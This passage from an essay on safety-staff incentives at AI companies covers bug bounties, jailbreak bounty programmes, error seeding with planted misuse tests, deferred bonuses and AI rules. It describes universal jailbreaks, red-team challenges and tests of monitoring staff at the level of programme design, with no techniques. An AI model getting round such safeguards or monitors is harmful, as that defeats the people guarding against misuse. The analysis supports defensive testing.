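Each formula costs the company $200,000 over the year. Under the first two, the team earns four times as much in its worst quarter as in its best. A bonus for few reported flaws rewards people for not looking for flaws. The team can collect it without lying, simply by spending its time on other work, which the launch already encourages.

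Reversing the first formula, so that the team earns $2,000 for each flaw it reports, would fix the payments in this year but would penalize the team in a year when it made the model safer. Suppose the team still finds 80% of flaws but also improves the safeguards, so that new flaws fall from 50 in the first quarter to 38, 25 and 13 in the next three. It would again report about 40, 30, 20 and 10 flaws, and its quarterly pay would fall by three-quarters over the year. Any bonus based only on the number of reports would be the same in the good year and the bad one.

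Planted flaws can. The careful team would catch about 16 of the 20 every quarter. They also let the company estimate how many real flaws there are, using a method that software engineers call error seeding:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws caught

The team reported ten flaws in the last quarter of each year, which gives 10 × 20 / 4 = 50 for the bad year and 10 × 20 / 16, or about 13, for the good year.

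### Problems with repair times

Repair time is still worth measuring, since known but unfixed flaws endanger customers. But an average of completed repairs is misleading because it leaves out flaws that are still open. If a team fixes nine easy flaws in two days each and leaves a hard one open for 90 days, that average is two days. Including the age of the open flaw raises it to 10.8 days. A bonus based only on completed repairs would pay the team to leave the hard flaw open until the next bonus period.

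A bonus for fast repairs needs a clock that starts and stops at the right moments. If it starts when someone logs a flaw, staff can investigate first and log the flaw when the repair is nearly ready. If it stops at the first patch, a bad patch earns the same bonus as a good one. Microsoft's SharePoint patch of July 8, 2025 would have stopped the clock nearly two weeks before the company issued updates that worked. Someone other than the person who made the fix should test it before the clock stops.

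### How to plant flaws

Airports already use planted tests, in which software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An AI company could add invented conversations, in which a user seeks help with an attack, to the ones its monitoring staff review. To test a red team, it could weaken one filter in a private copy of the model and see whether anyone finds the gap. It shouldn't weaken the version that customers use.

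The tests need to look real. If every planted conversation comes from a new account or uses similar wording, staff will learn to recognise the tests and catch all of them while missing actual misuse. As with the test attacks for a launch freeze, people outside the team should write the tests and keep changing them. Even then, they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Each test also takes staff time away from real cases.

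Chance also affects the result. A team that catches 80% of flaws on average will catch 13 or fewer of 20 planted flaws in about 9% of quarters. If the company paid the bonus only for 14 or more, that team would lose it about once every three years. Paying for each flaw caught avoids that threshold, and a yearly score based on 80 planted flaws would be about twice as precise as a quarterly one.

The company also has to avoid Transocean's mistake of combining small and large dangers in one score. Suppose 18 of the 20 planted flaws let users write scam emails, and the other two let them get help with a biological weapon. A team that caught all 18 and missed the other two would score 90% and earn $90,000 of a possible $100,000. The company would do better to score the two kinds separately, and to pay no bonus for the quarter if the team missed a planted flaw of the most dangerous kind.

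## Bug bounties and the effort of outside red-teamers over time

A company can also check its safety team's work with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Software companies have run bug bounties for years. Every report has a date, so the records show how quickly outsiders find flaws in the weeks and years after a bounty opens. They don't show how many hours people spend searching, so a drop in reports doesn't prove that people are searching less.

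### How finds decline as a bounty gets older

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne, a website that runs them for other organisations. Their data covered rewards paid from the site's start in December 2013 to February 2016.

Most of the bounties had a burst of finds within weeks of opening and then a long decline. For a typical bounty, the researchers estimated that

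finds per week ∝ t^(−0.4)

where t is the time since it opened. A bounty with 100 finds in its first week would have about 57 in week 4, 40 in week 10 and 21 in week 52. If outside searches for flaws in AI models followed the same curve, the weekly number would fall by 50% to 60% in the six to ten weeks between Anthropic's recent releases.

Some bounties didn't follow this curve. Researchers found bugs in Twitter at an almost constant rate, and finds at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its bounty opened. Maillart and colleagues suggest marketing or media attention as possible reasons but had no data on either.

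They also examined how many flaws each person found. The table compares a researcher's tenth find with the first, using their estimates.

| | Within one bounty | Across all bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers who get as far as ten finds, relative to one | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Total earned by then, relative to the first reward | 25 times | 17 times |
| The two multiplied | 0.35 | 1.5 |

The last row shows Maillart and colleagues' measure of a person's incentive to keep looking for bugs. Within one bounty, rewards rise with each find, but the chance of getting that far falls faster, so the measure falls. Across all bounties it rises, which gives people a reason to move between them. Maillart and colleagues think each person brings particular skills and ways of thinking to a piece of software, and finds it much harder to make progress after exhausting them.

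The same figures could arise even if the search didn't get harder for anyone. Many people report a single flaw they came across while using a product and never meant to look for another. The researchers had no data on how long anyone searched, so they couldn't separate these people from those who tried again and failed.

New bounties also drew reports away from existing ones. For each new bounty that opened in a month, existing ones received about 1.2 fewer reports each, after allowing for their age, their typical reward and the popularity of the organisation's website. Older bounties lost fewer reports than newer ones, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most. When the researchers compared each bounty with its own record, the estimated loss was 1.2 reports for a brand-new bounty and fell to zero after about 16 months. Perhaps the people most willing to move had already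 left by then.

### What an hour of searching is worth

Suppose a bounty pays $10,000 for a valid find, and a skilled researcher has a 2% chance of making one in each hour of work. An hour is then worth $200 to her on average. The table shows how this value changes as the easier flaws run out.

| Chance of a find per hour | Hours per find | Value of an hour at $10,000 | Reward that keeps an hour worth $200 |
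|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | $200 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $100 | $20,000 |
| 0.5% | 200 | $50 | $40,000 |

A red-teamer who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere stops when her chance of finding a flaw in an hour falls below 1%. The remaining flaws each take more than 100 hours to find, which may not deter a well-funded attacker. The red-teamer will leave earlier if another company opens a bounty on new software, where the chance is still 2%.

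To keep an outside red-teamer's effort steady, the company would have to quadruple the reward, and it may sensibly refuse. If an average flaw would cause $30,000 of damage, paying $40,000 to learn about it loses money. But learning about a flaw that could help someone make a biological weapon is worth far more than $40,000.

Raising the reward on a published schedule creates a different problem, because it can give researchers a reason to delay reporting. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Andy Ozment for a reward that rises steadily until someone reports the flaw, with nothing for anyone who reports it later. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw worth $10,000 today and $12,000 next month. Waiting has the higher expected reward if the chance that someone else reports the flaw first is below one in six, but customers are exposed while the researcher waits.

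A 2023 proposal went well beyond bounties and suggested very large prizes for advances in AI safety. A hypothetical $10 million prize would be worth $100 an hour to someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning it in each hour of work. But winning would take that person about 50 years of full-time work on average, and few people can work that long for a possible prize. Such a prize would also reward a finished discovery, so it would do little to encourage the weekly upkeep of a released model.

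### Higher rewards at Google and OpenAI

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which had stayed roughly the same since 2013. The maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

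| Type of flaw | Finds per month before | Finds per month after | Change in finds | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% |

Elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in reward, measures how strongly people respond to pay. It was only 0.21 for all flaws, but 1.34 for the exceptional reports. The second figure is based on a few reports a month, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39.

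When higher rewards bring in few additional flaws, each one is expensive, because the company also pays more for flaws it would have heard about anyway. Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying the number of flaws found by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw, although the reports also improved.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. People who had taken part before the change also found more of the valuable flaws. These findings partly contradict the advice of Maillart and colleagues that companies should recruit new researchers instead of trying harder to keep the successful ones. They also show that a bounty can attract more useful reports after a decade, at least on software that keeps changing and so gains new flaws.

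Wang and colleagues are cautious about concluding that higher rewards caused the increase. Two other Google bounties whose published rewards stayed the same showed no significant change, which supports that explanation. But a test found no clear evidence that the total number of finds jumped suddenly in July 2024. When the researchers excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, though the number of valuable finds still did.

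OpenAI has a similar bounty for ordinary security flaws, which it opened in April 2023. It had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, when it raised the top payment from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The rate rose from about 9 rewarded reports a month to 17. The higher reward doesn't explain the whole increase, because OpenAI also released new products that year and hackers got better tools.

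In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again and added bonuses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a five-level loyalty scheme and short campaigns for newly launched features. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the largest payment. A base of $100,000 is multiplied by 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a good report, and the top loyalty level brings it to $171,925.

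The same report on an older feature would earn $132,250. To earn the same on average, a researcher would need a 30% higher chance of success on the old feature than on the new one. New code probably contains more undiscovered flaws, and Maillart and colleagues recommended directing people towards major updates. But outsiders then have the same reason as a company's own staff to focus on whatever has just launched.

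### The safety bounties

Security bounties cover faults such as those that let attackers steal accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate bounties for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Most of the money is for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Anthropic considers these the greatest risk.

In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the public challenge that followed in February 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic invited selected researchers to test another unreleased version (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a standing bounty on its latest model.

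OpenAI opened its first biological jailbreak bounty in July 2025, after releasing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). It later opened separate bounties for GPT-5 (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025) and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026 it replaced these with a private programme that has no end date (OpenAI, 2026).

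| Bounty | Who could take part | Highest reward | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The public | $20,000 | One week |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Until May 18 |
| Anthropic, standing bounty (terms of March 2026) | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No end date |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000 | Testing from September 16, 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000, then $50,000 | Until July 27, 2026 |
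| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No end date |

A valid jailbreak has to pass a fixed test. For GPT-5, a single prompt had to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions without triggering the model's moderation. Anthropic's standing bounty also uses a set of harmful biological questions. Staff grade the answers for detail and accuracy, and Anthropic alone decides the reward based on that grade.

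Some of these offers paid only the first person to succeed. Once someone had won, nobody else could earn anything from the offer by searching further, however many flaws remained. Anthropic's standing bounty pays for each new universal jailbreak, so others still have a reason to keep searching after one person wins.

OpenAI's programme has no end date, but the model it covers changes. After July 27, 2026, researchers could earn rewards only for GPT-5.6, so OpenAI stopped paying for attacks on GPT-5.5 about three months after that model's bounty opened for applications. Anthropic similarly gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model. Neither programme pays researchers to keep attacking older models that customers still use.

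OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty for other kinds of misuse, announced in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, attacks that make an AI agent leak its user's private data, if they work at least half the time. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program excludes jailbreaks because OpenAI handles the serious ones through its private bounties.

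### Results so far

Anthropic's February 2025 challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat messages. Four teams, one of which found a universal jailbreak, won a total of $55,000. Participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours by the day before the challenge ended, according to a post by Anthropic's Jan Leike reproduced in The Decoder (2025). The prize money therefore averaged at most about $15 an hour, and most participants received nothing. Many must have taken part for the challenge or the reputation.

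VentureBeat describes an earlier test in which nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026), Anthropic announced in January 2026 that 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system had also produced none.

The 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are weak evidence that the newer system is better than the one in the February challenge. Suppose it were no better, and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be e^(−1700/3700), or 63%. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 11,000 hours. The comparison also depends on the attackers' skill, which may have differed between the two tests.

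OpenAI didn't say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had beaten the GPT-5.5 test.

### Narrow scope, secrecy and short windows

A bounty covers only the flaws its rules describe. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered one product, Codex Desktop, and five biology questions. Excessive flattery like GPT-4o's in April 2025 fits none of the categories in OpenAI's public bounty, although the company considers other reports case by case. OpenAI set these limits because it wants reports of real harm with a definite remedy, not examples of a model being rude or repeating what a search engine would find.

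Companies and researchers can disagree about what counts as a real jailbreak. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest were general information already public. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale, according to Quartz (2026). The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it does so, how easily someone could use it for harm, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

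Secrecy is a more serious problem. Participants in both companies' private bounties have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they can say that they took part, but they need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also can't discuss the test questions or the safeguards. Secrecy makes sense before a fix, because publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers. After the fix, it mostly stops outsiders from checking that the fix worked. It also prevents researchers from building a reputation on their best finds, so the company may have to pay more to get the same effort.

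Anthropic said it limited its May 2025 bounty to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. Fewer participants probably find fewer flaws, since Maillart and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of researchers slightly more than doubles the flaws found. But staff have to read every report, including the bad ones. The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

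Short bounty windows suit testing before release, when the company needs results by a deadline, and they capture the early burst of interest. They miss attacks invented later. Both companies now have bounties with no end date, so this problem is smaller than it was in 2025.

### What outsiders can and can't do for an in-house team

Outsiders sometimes find serious flaws that a company's staff have missed. In 2026, researchers from the startup Hacktron AI, working within OpenAI's bounty rules, got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private software repository. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI fixed the flaws after the researchers disclosed them. Nobody knows how often this happens. Wang and colleagues list as an open question whether Google's own engineers would have found the flaws reported through its bounty.

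A company could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing two lists. Suppose its red team finds 40 flaws in a month, outsiders working separately find 20, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders caught a quarter of the red team's flaws. If they also caught a quarter of all the flaws, the total is 80. The two groups found 50 between them, so about 30 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

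Bounties can also test a company's monitoring. Anthropic knows which accounts belong to participants, so it can check whether its detectors flagged their attacks, which is one of the stated aims of its standing bounty. Participants can't do the monitoring themselves because they can't see what ordinary customers are doing. They also can't see training data or internal test results, which makes some flaws hard to find.

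The company still has to repair the flaws that outsiders find, so a bounty adds to its staff's work. Suppose a new bounty brings 200 reports in its first month and 20 are valid. At one hour to check each report and ten hours to repair each valid flaw, that is 400 hours of work, or two and a half people working full time for that month. If finds follow the usual pattern, most of this work arrives soon after the bounty opens. A bounty that opens on release day would need the most staff when the red team is tired from the launch and managers want people for the next model. Opening it before release, as Anthropic did in May 2025, would move much of the repair work to a time when the coming launch gives everyone a reason to finish it.

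## Deferred bonuses in banking, and what AI rules say about staff incentives

A bug bounty pays for a flaw that someone has already found, but a company that pays staff a bonus on release day has to judge their work before most flaws have come to light. Banks have a similar problem, because a banker can collect a bonus for a loan years before the borrower stops paying. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators in many countries made banks hold back part of their staff's bonuses.

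Deferral means paying part of a bonus months or years after the work it rewards. Bankers use "malus" to mean cancelling bonus money the employer still owes, and "clawback" to mean recovering money it has already paid.

### What a company knows at each payment date

Suppose a released model has flaws that safety staff should have caught, and that undiscovered flaws surface at a constant rate of 10% a month. The share that has surfaced after t months is

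share known = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

so the company knows about 45% of the flaws after 6 months, 70% after 12 and 91% after 24.

Two invented engineers are each responsible for the safeguards on a different model. The careful one leaves 10 flaws at release and the careless one leaves 20. The company promises each of them $100,000, minus $5,000 for every flaw they left that has surfaced by the payment date. The difference between their bonuses is the reward for taking care. But a dollar next year is worth less to an engineer than a dollar now, partly because she might leave and lose it. The last column applies an assumed discount of about 2% for each month of waiting.

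| Payment date | Share known | Known flaws (careful, careless) | Reward for care | Its value at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0% | 0 and 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 months | 45% | 4.5 and 9.0 | $23,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 months | 70% | 7.0 and 14.0 | $35,000 | $27,000 |
| 24 months | 91% | 9.1 and 18.2 | $45,000 | $28,000 |
| 48 months | 99% | 9.9 and 19.8 | $50,000 | $19,000 |

On release day, the company would pay both engineers the full $100,000. After six months, it could take fewer than half of the flaws into account, and there would still be about a 7% chance that, through luck, the careful engineer had at least as many known flaws as the careless one. After a year, that chance would be below 1%.

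A longer wait keeps improving the information, but the reward eventually loses value faster than the information improves. In this example the best date is

t = (1/0.1) × ln(1 + 0.1/0.02)

or about 18 months. If each month of waiting took 5% off the value, it would be 11 months. A four-year delay, the UK minimum for bankers, would encourage care slightly less than a six-month delay.

The deduction also gives staff a reason not to report flaws, just as bonuses based on injury counts may discourage workers from reporting injuries. People outside the team should therefore count the flaws.

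### How a forced delay can reduce care

The example keeps the bonus formula fixed, but an employer can change it. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) analyzes what happens when a regulator sets a minimum delay and the employer adjusts everything else.

In their model, a bank manager's care makes the bank less likely to fail for years afterwards. The shareholders can't see how careful she is, but the longer the bank survives, the more likely it is that she did her job well. They therefore promise her a bonus if the bank is still in business on a chosen date. To get a given level of care, they need

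B · I(t) = c′(a)

B is what the bonus is worth to the manager at the start, I(t) is how much shareholders can learn about her care from the bank's survival to date t, and c′(a) is the added burden on her of taking a little more care. Shareholders who want more care can make the bonus bigger or pay it later. In the simplest case, the bank's chance of failing is the same every year, and I(t) grows in proportion to t. If the manager's annual discount rate is 25 percentage points higher than the shareholders' and no rival is bidding for her, the best time to pay the bonus is after 1/0.25, or four, years.

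If a regulator requires a manager's bonus to be paid later and nothing else in her contract changes, she could become more careful or less careful. She has more reason to be careful because a longer record reveals more about her work. But the same sum is worth less to her when it comes later, and she is more likely to lose it through bad luck.

In practice, shareholders will respond to a forced delay in bonuses by changing the contract. They can raise the bonus or move money into salary and still get whatever level of care they want. The delay works like a tax on them. They will choose more care only if the delay adds less to the cost of employing a careful manager than to the cost of employing a careless one.

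Hoffmann and colleagues find that a moderate minimum delay reliably increases care when rivals compete hard for the manager. If other offers fix the total value of her pay, shareholders who want more care have to make her wait longer for it. Contracts that encourage a lot of care therefore already pay late. A minimum delay makes only the contracts that encourage less care more expensive, which pushes shareholders towards more care.

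If rivals aren't competing for her, shareholders can also get more care with a bigger bonus. The effect of a moderate delay then depends on how quickly information arrives. When the chance of failure is constant, a slightly longer delay doesn't change how much care she takes. A very long delay always reduces care, with or without rivals, because getting more care requires a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to delay.

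Clawback rules for bonuses add little in this model. Shareholders who have to wait until year four will make the bonus depend on survival until then anyway. They can also replace part of the bonus with salary, which the clawback doesn't cover.

In a summary of the paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) argue that badly designed bonuses are a symptom of bank shareholders wanting too much risk, because they expect a government rescue if the bank fails. They say the better remedy is to make shareholders put more of their own money at stake. Similarly, an AI company whose leaders care mainly about the next launch could obey a deferral rule but adjust the rest of its pay so that staff still put launches first. A company that wants its released models maintained well has less need of a rule. In the paper's economic model, shareholders delay bonuses even without a regulator, because the information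 they gain by waiting justifies the delay.

An earlier economic model is closer to safety work. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp consider a bank employee who divides her effort between winning business and being diligent. Diligence makes loan defaults or customer cancellations less likely later. A new customer is visible at once, like a launch, but the results of diligence take time to appear, so the bank defers the bonus to reward diligence.

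### The UK bank rules and the 2025 change

The UK rules apply to "material risk takers", people whose work can have a large effect on a bank's risks. Barclays alone had 1,746 of them, according to the 2021 summary by Hoffmann and colleagues. The latest version of the rules is in *PS21/25* (2025), a joint policy statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority. A bank can exempt people from deferral if they earn no more than £660,000 in total and no more than 33% of that is variable pay.

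| | Old rules | Rules from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay | 7 years for certain senior managers, 5 for others | 4 years for everyone covered |
| Share deferred | 40%, or 60% for high earners | 40% of the first £660,000, 60% of the rest |
| First deferred payment | Not until year three for some senior managers | Gradual payment from the date of the award |
| Deferred part of a £1 million bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |

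At least half of a bonus must be paid in shares or similar instruments. Banks can cancel deferred pay after misconduct or a failure of risk management, and they must consider cutting the pay of responsible people further up the management chain. They can also claw back money already paid, within a period that Hoffmann and colleagues put at seven to ten years.

The regulators first proposed deferring senior managers' bonuses for five years, then settled on four after hearing from banks and others. The PRA's internal analysis showed that 70% of the bad outcomes of recent years had come to light within four years of the decisions that led to them, but fewer than half within three. Two respondents had asked for three years, at least for less senior staff. The regulators also wanted a simpler rule, closer to those of other countries, that would help UK banks compete for staff.

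They acknowledged that more problems might now surface after the bank had paid out. In response, they said banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and can cut a person's other bonuses if the one for the year in question has already been paid.

The 70% figure overstates the power of malus. Suppose a bank pays the £468,000 in four equal yearly instalments of £117,000. After three years, only one instalment is unpaid, about 12% of the original £1 million, while more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to emerge. For most of those outcomes, the bank would have to cut later bonuses or ask people to return money they may have spent.

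Unlike in the example of the two engineers, the bad outcomes in the PRA's numbers don't surface at a constant rate. If they did, and 70% were known after four years, about 59% would be known after three, but the PRA's figure is below half. Bad decisions at banks seem to stay hidden for a while and then surface more quickly. If flaws in AI models followed the same pattern, a bonus paid after six months would reflect even fewer of them than in the example.

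### Has deferral changed what bankers do?

There is little direct evidence on whether deferring bonuses works. The PRA's statement gives figures on when bad outcomes appear, but none on whether deferral has made them less common. Regulators introduced deferral while they were also tightening capital rules and memories of the financial crisis were fresh, so a fall in risk-taking would be hard to attribute to deferral.

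The evidence on pay is slightly better. Hoffmann and colleagues cite Colonnello and others (2018) as showing that banks change salaries or the size of bonuses when regulators restrict bonuses. The UK regulators think loosening the rules could also change pay, with shorter deferral leading banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary. If so, a study that looked only at the timing of bonuses would miss part of the effect.

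Most of the evidence on departures comes from what banks have told regulators. Several said looser rules would help them attract staff. Three said needing the PRA's approval for retention awards had made it harder to keep people, and the PRA has since stopped expecting advance notice of these awards. Banks benefit from looser rules, so their complaints don't show how many people left because of deferral.

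A researcher could compare bankers just above and just below the £660,000 exemption threshold, although banks can adjust pay to put people on whichever side they prefer. A researcher could also compare outcomes before and after the 2025 change, but if three in ten bad outcomes still take more than four years to surface, a fair comparison won't be possible until about 2030.

### Measures 3.5, 8.2 and 8.3 of the EU code

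AI companies have no equivalent of the UK bank rules. The closest is the EU's voluntary safety code, which the European Commission published in 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies with the law behind the code. The Commission's power to enforce that law was due to start in August 2026.

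Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model after release, collecting information about its capabilities and effects to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. The code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories also have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, usually including a version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much more open than those of the bounties that bar participants from describing a jailbreak even after it is fixed.

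The requirement for outside access covers only the most capable versions on the market. A signatory also has to update its report on its most capable models every six months, unless, for example, it will release a more capable model within a month. When a company releases a new model every six to ten weeks, one model may never remain its most capable for long enough to need a routine update. The general duty to monitor lasts for the model's whole life, but these more specific checks apply mostly to the newest models, which staff also tend to move to.

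Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for any of these, so a company that moved half of a model's monitoring team to the next launch wouldn't automatically break the code, but it would have to be able to defend the decision.

A developer can satisfy the neighbouring Measure 8.1 by giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. If that executive has some say over staffing, this could protect post-release work from a manager whose bonus depends on the next launch.

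Measure 8.3 is the only one of these that mentions incentives. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of indicators of this. The third is giving risk staff incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and "encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks. Others include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

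The code lists incentives as one of seven example indicators of a healthy culture, not as a separate duty, so its wording is weaker than the requirement Kodama and Chen describe. A signatory could argue that its culture is healthy because it meets the other six. "Incentives" might also mean promotion or recognition rather than money. The measure doesn't prohibit launch bonuses, require deferral or include guidance on how large a bonus should be.

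The incentives cover people who reduce risks as well as those who assess them, so they include engineers who repair safeguards after a release. But their stated aim is unbiased judgment, which relates more closely to concerns about evaluators owning stock than to concerns about neglected upkeep. A company could pay its evaluators entirely in cash and do well on this indicator, yet still give nobody a reason to review alerts on an old model.

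### Safety frameworks and the missing detail on pay

Each signatory has to write a safety framework that describes how it divides responsibility for risk, and it could explain its staff incentives there. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Anthropic doesn't mention pay in its roadmap or in the part of its policy that introduces the roadmap.

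If a company's public documents don't mention a bonus scheme, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore have described a scheme to the AI Office without telling anyone else. It could publish a few lines on how it pays and promotes risk staff without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

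### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. According to Kodama and Chen's guide, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects staff who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The guide mentions no rule on pay in either law.

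The California law could still affect pay indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it promised in the framework to base part of its safety staff's bonuses on how a model performs a year after release, it could be fined for quietly dropping the promise. The risk of a fine would make the bonus scheme more credible to staff, but it also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

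Whistleblower protection matters more directly to someone with a large unpaid bonus. In California, a developer can't retaliate against risk staff for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about reasonable concerns over a catastrophic risk. Cancelling a bonus because of such a report would presumably count as retaliation, although the company might give another reason for the cancellation.

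On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

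- They monitor their models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

Much of this is post-release safety work, but the accord doesn't mention pay, promotion or how large the internal team should be. A team can be responsible for getting problems fixed while every engineer who could fix them earns bonuses for other work.

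The board committee is probably the most useful part for pay, since boards often approve executives' bonuses. It could ask for the number of unrepaired flaws before approving those bonuses. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could include incentives. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

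### Would a deferred bonus suit safety staff?

The banking models give some support for a moderate delay in paying bonuses. Hoffmann and colleagues find that a moderate delay reliably increases care when employers compete hard for staff, as they do for AI safety staff. But in their main model, outside offers matter only when the manager signs the contract, after which she acts once and waits for her money. At an AI company, a rival can make a safety employee an offer at any point during the wait.

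Buy-outs seriously weaken deferred bonuses because they cancel the reward for care and appeal most to the least careful staff. One year after release, the careful engineer in the example can expect a bonus of about $65,000 and the careless one about $30,000. A rival company doesn't know how many flaws each of them left. If it offers to replace the full $100,000 for either of them, the careful engineer gains about $35,000 by moving and the careless one about $70,000.

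UK regulators have rules, with an exemption for small firms, on buy-outs, in which a new employer replaces the bonus a recruit gave up by leaving her old job. AI companies could similarly make a replacement bonus depend on what the old employer later finds about the recruit's work. She would then have to trust the company she had just left to judge that work fairly.

Rapid releases cause a different problem. If a company released a model every eight weeks and delayed bonuses by two years, an engineer who worked on every model would be waiting for about 13 bonuses at once, and might not know what she could still do to earn any of them. The company may also withdraw a model before the payment date. If it did so after 12 months, the 30% of flaws still hidden would never surface in use, so delaying the bonus another year would not reward care any more. Attackers may lose interest in an old model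 even earlier. A delay of about a year therefore seems more sensible than the four years used in banking.

Shared responsibility also weakens the incentive. Suppose ten careless engineers work on one model, and the company bases everyone's bonus on the team's average number of flaws. If one of them becomes careful, her own count falls by ten flaws, but the average falls by only one. After a year her bonus is $3,500 higher, compared with $35,000 higher if she had been judged alone. The company could trace each flaw to a person, but then people would have a reason to argue about blame and keep poor records. It would be better to accept a weak incentive for the team and give a stronger one to the manager who decides how many people look after the model.

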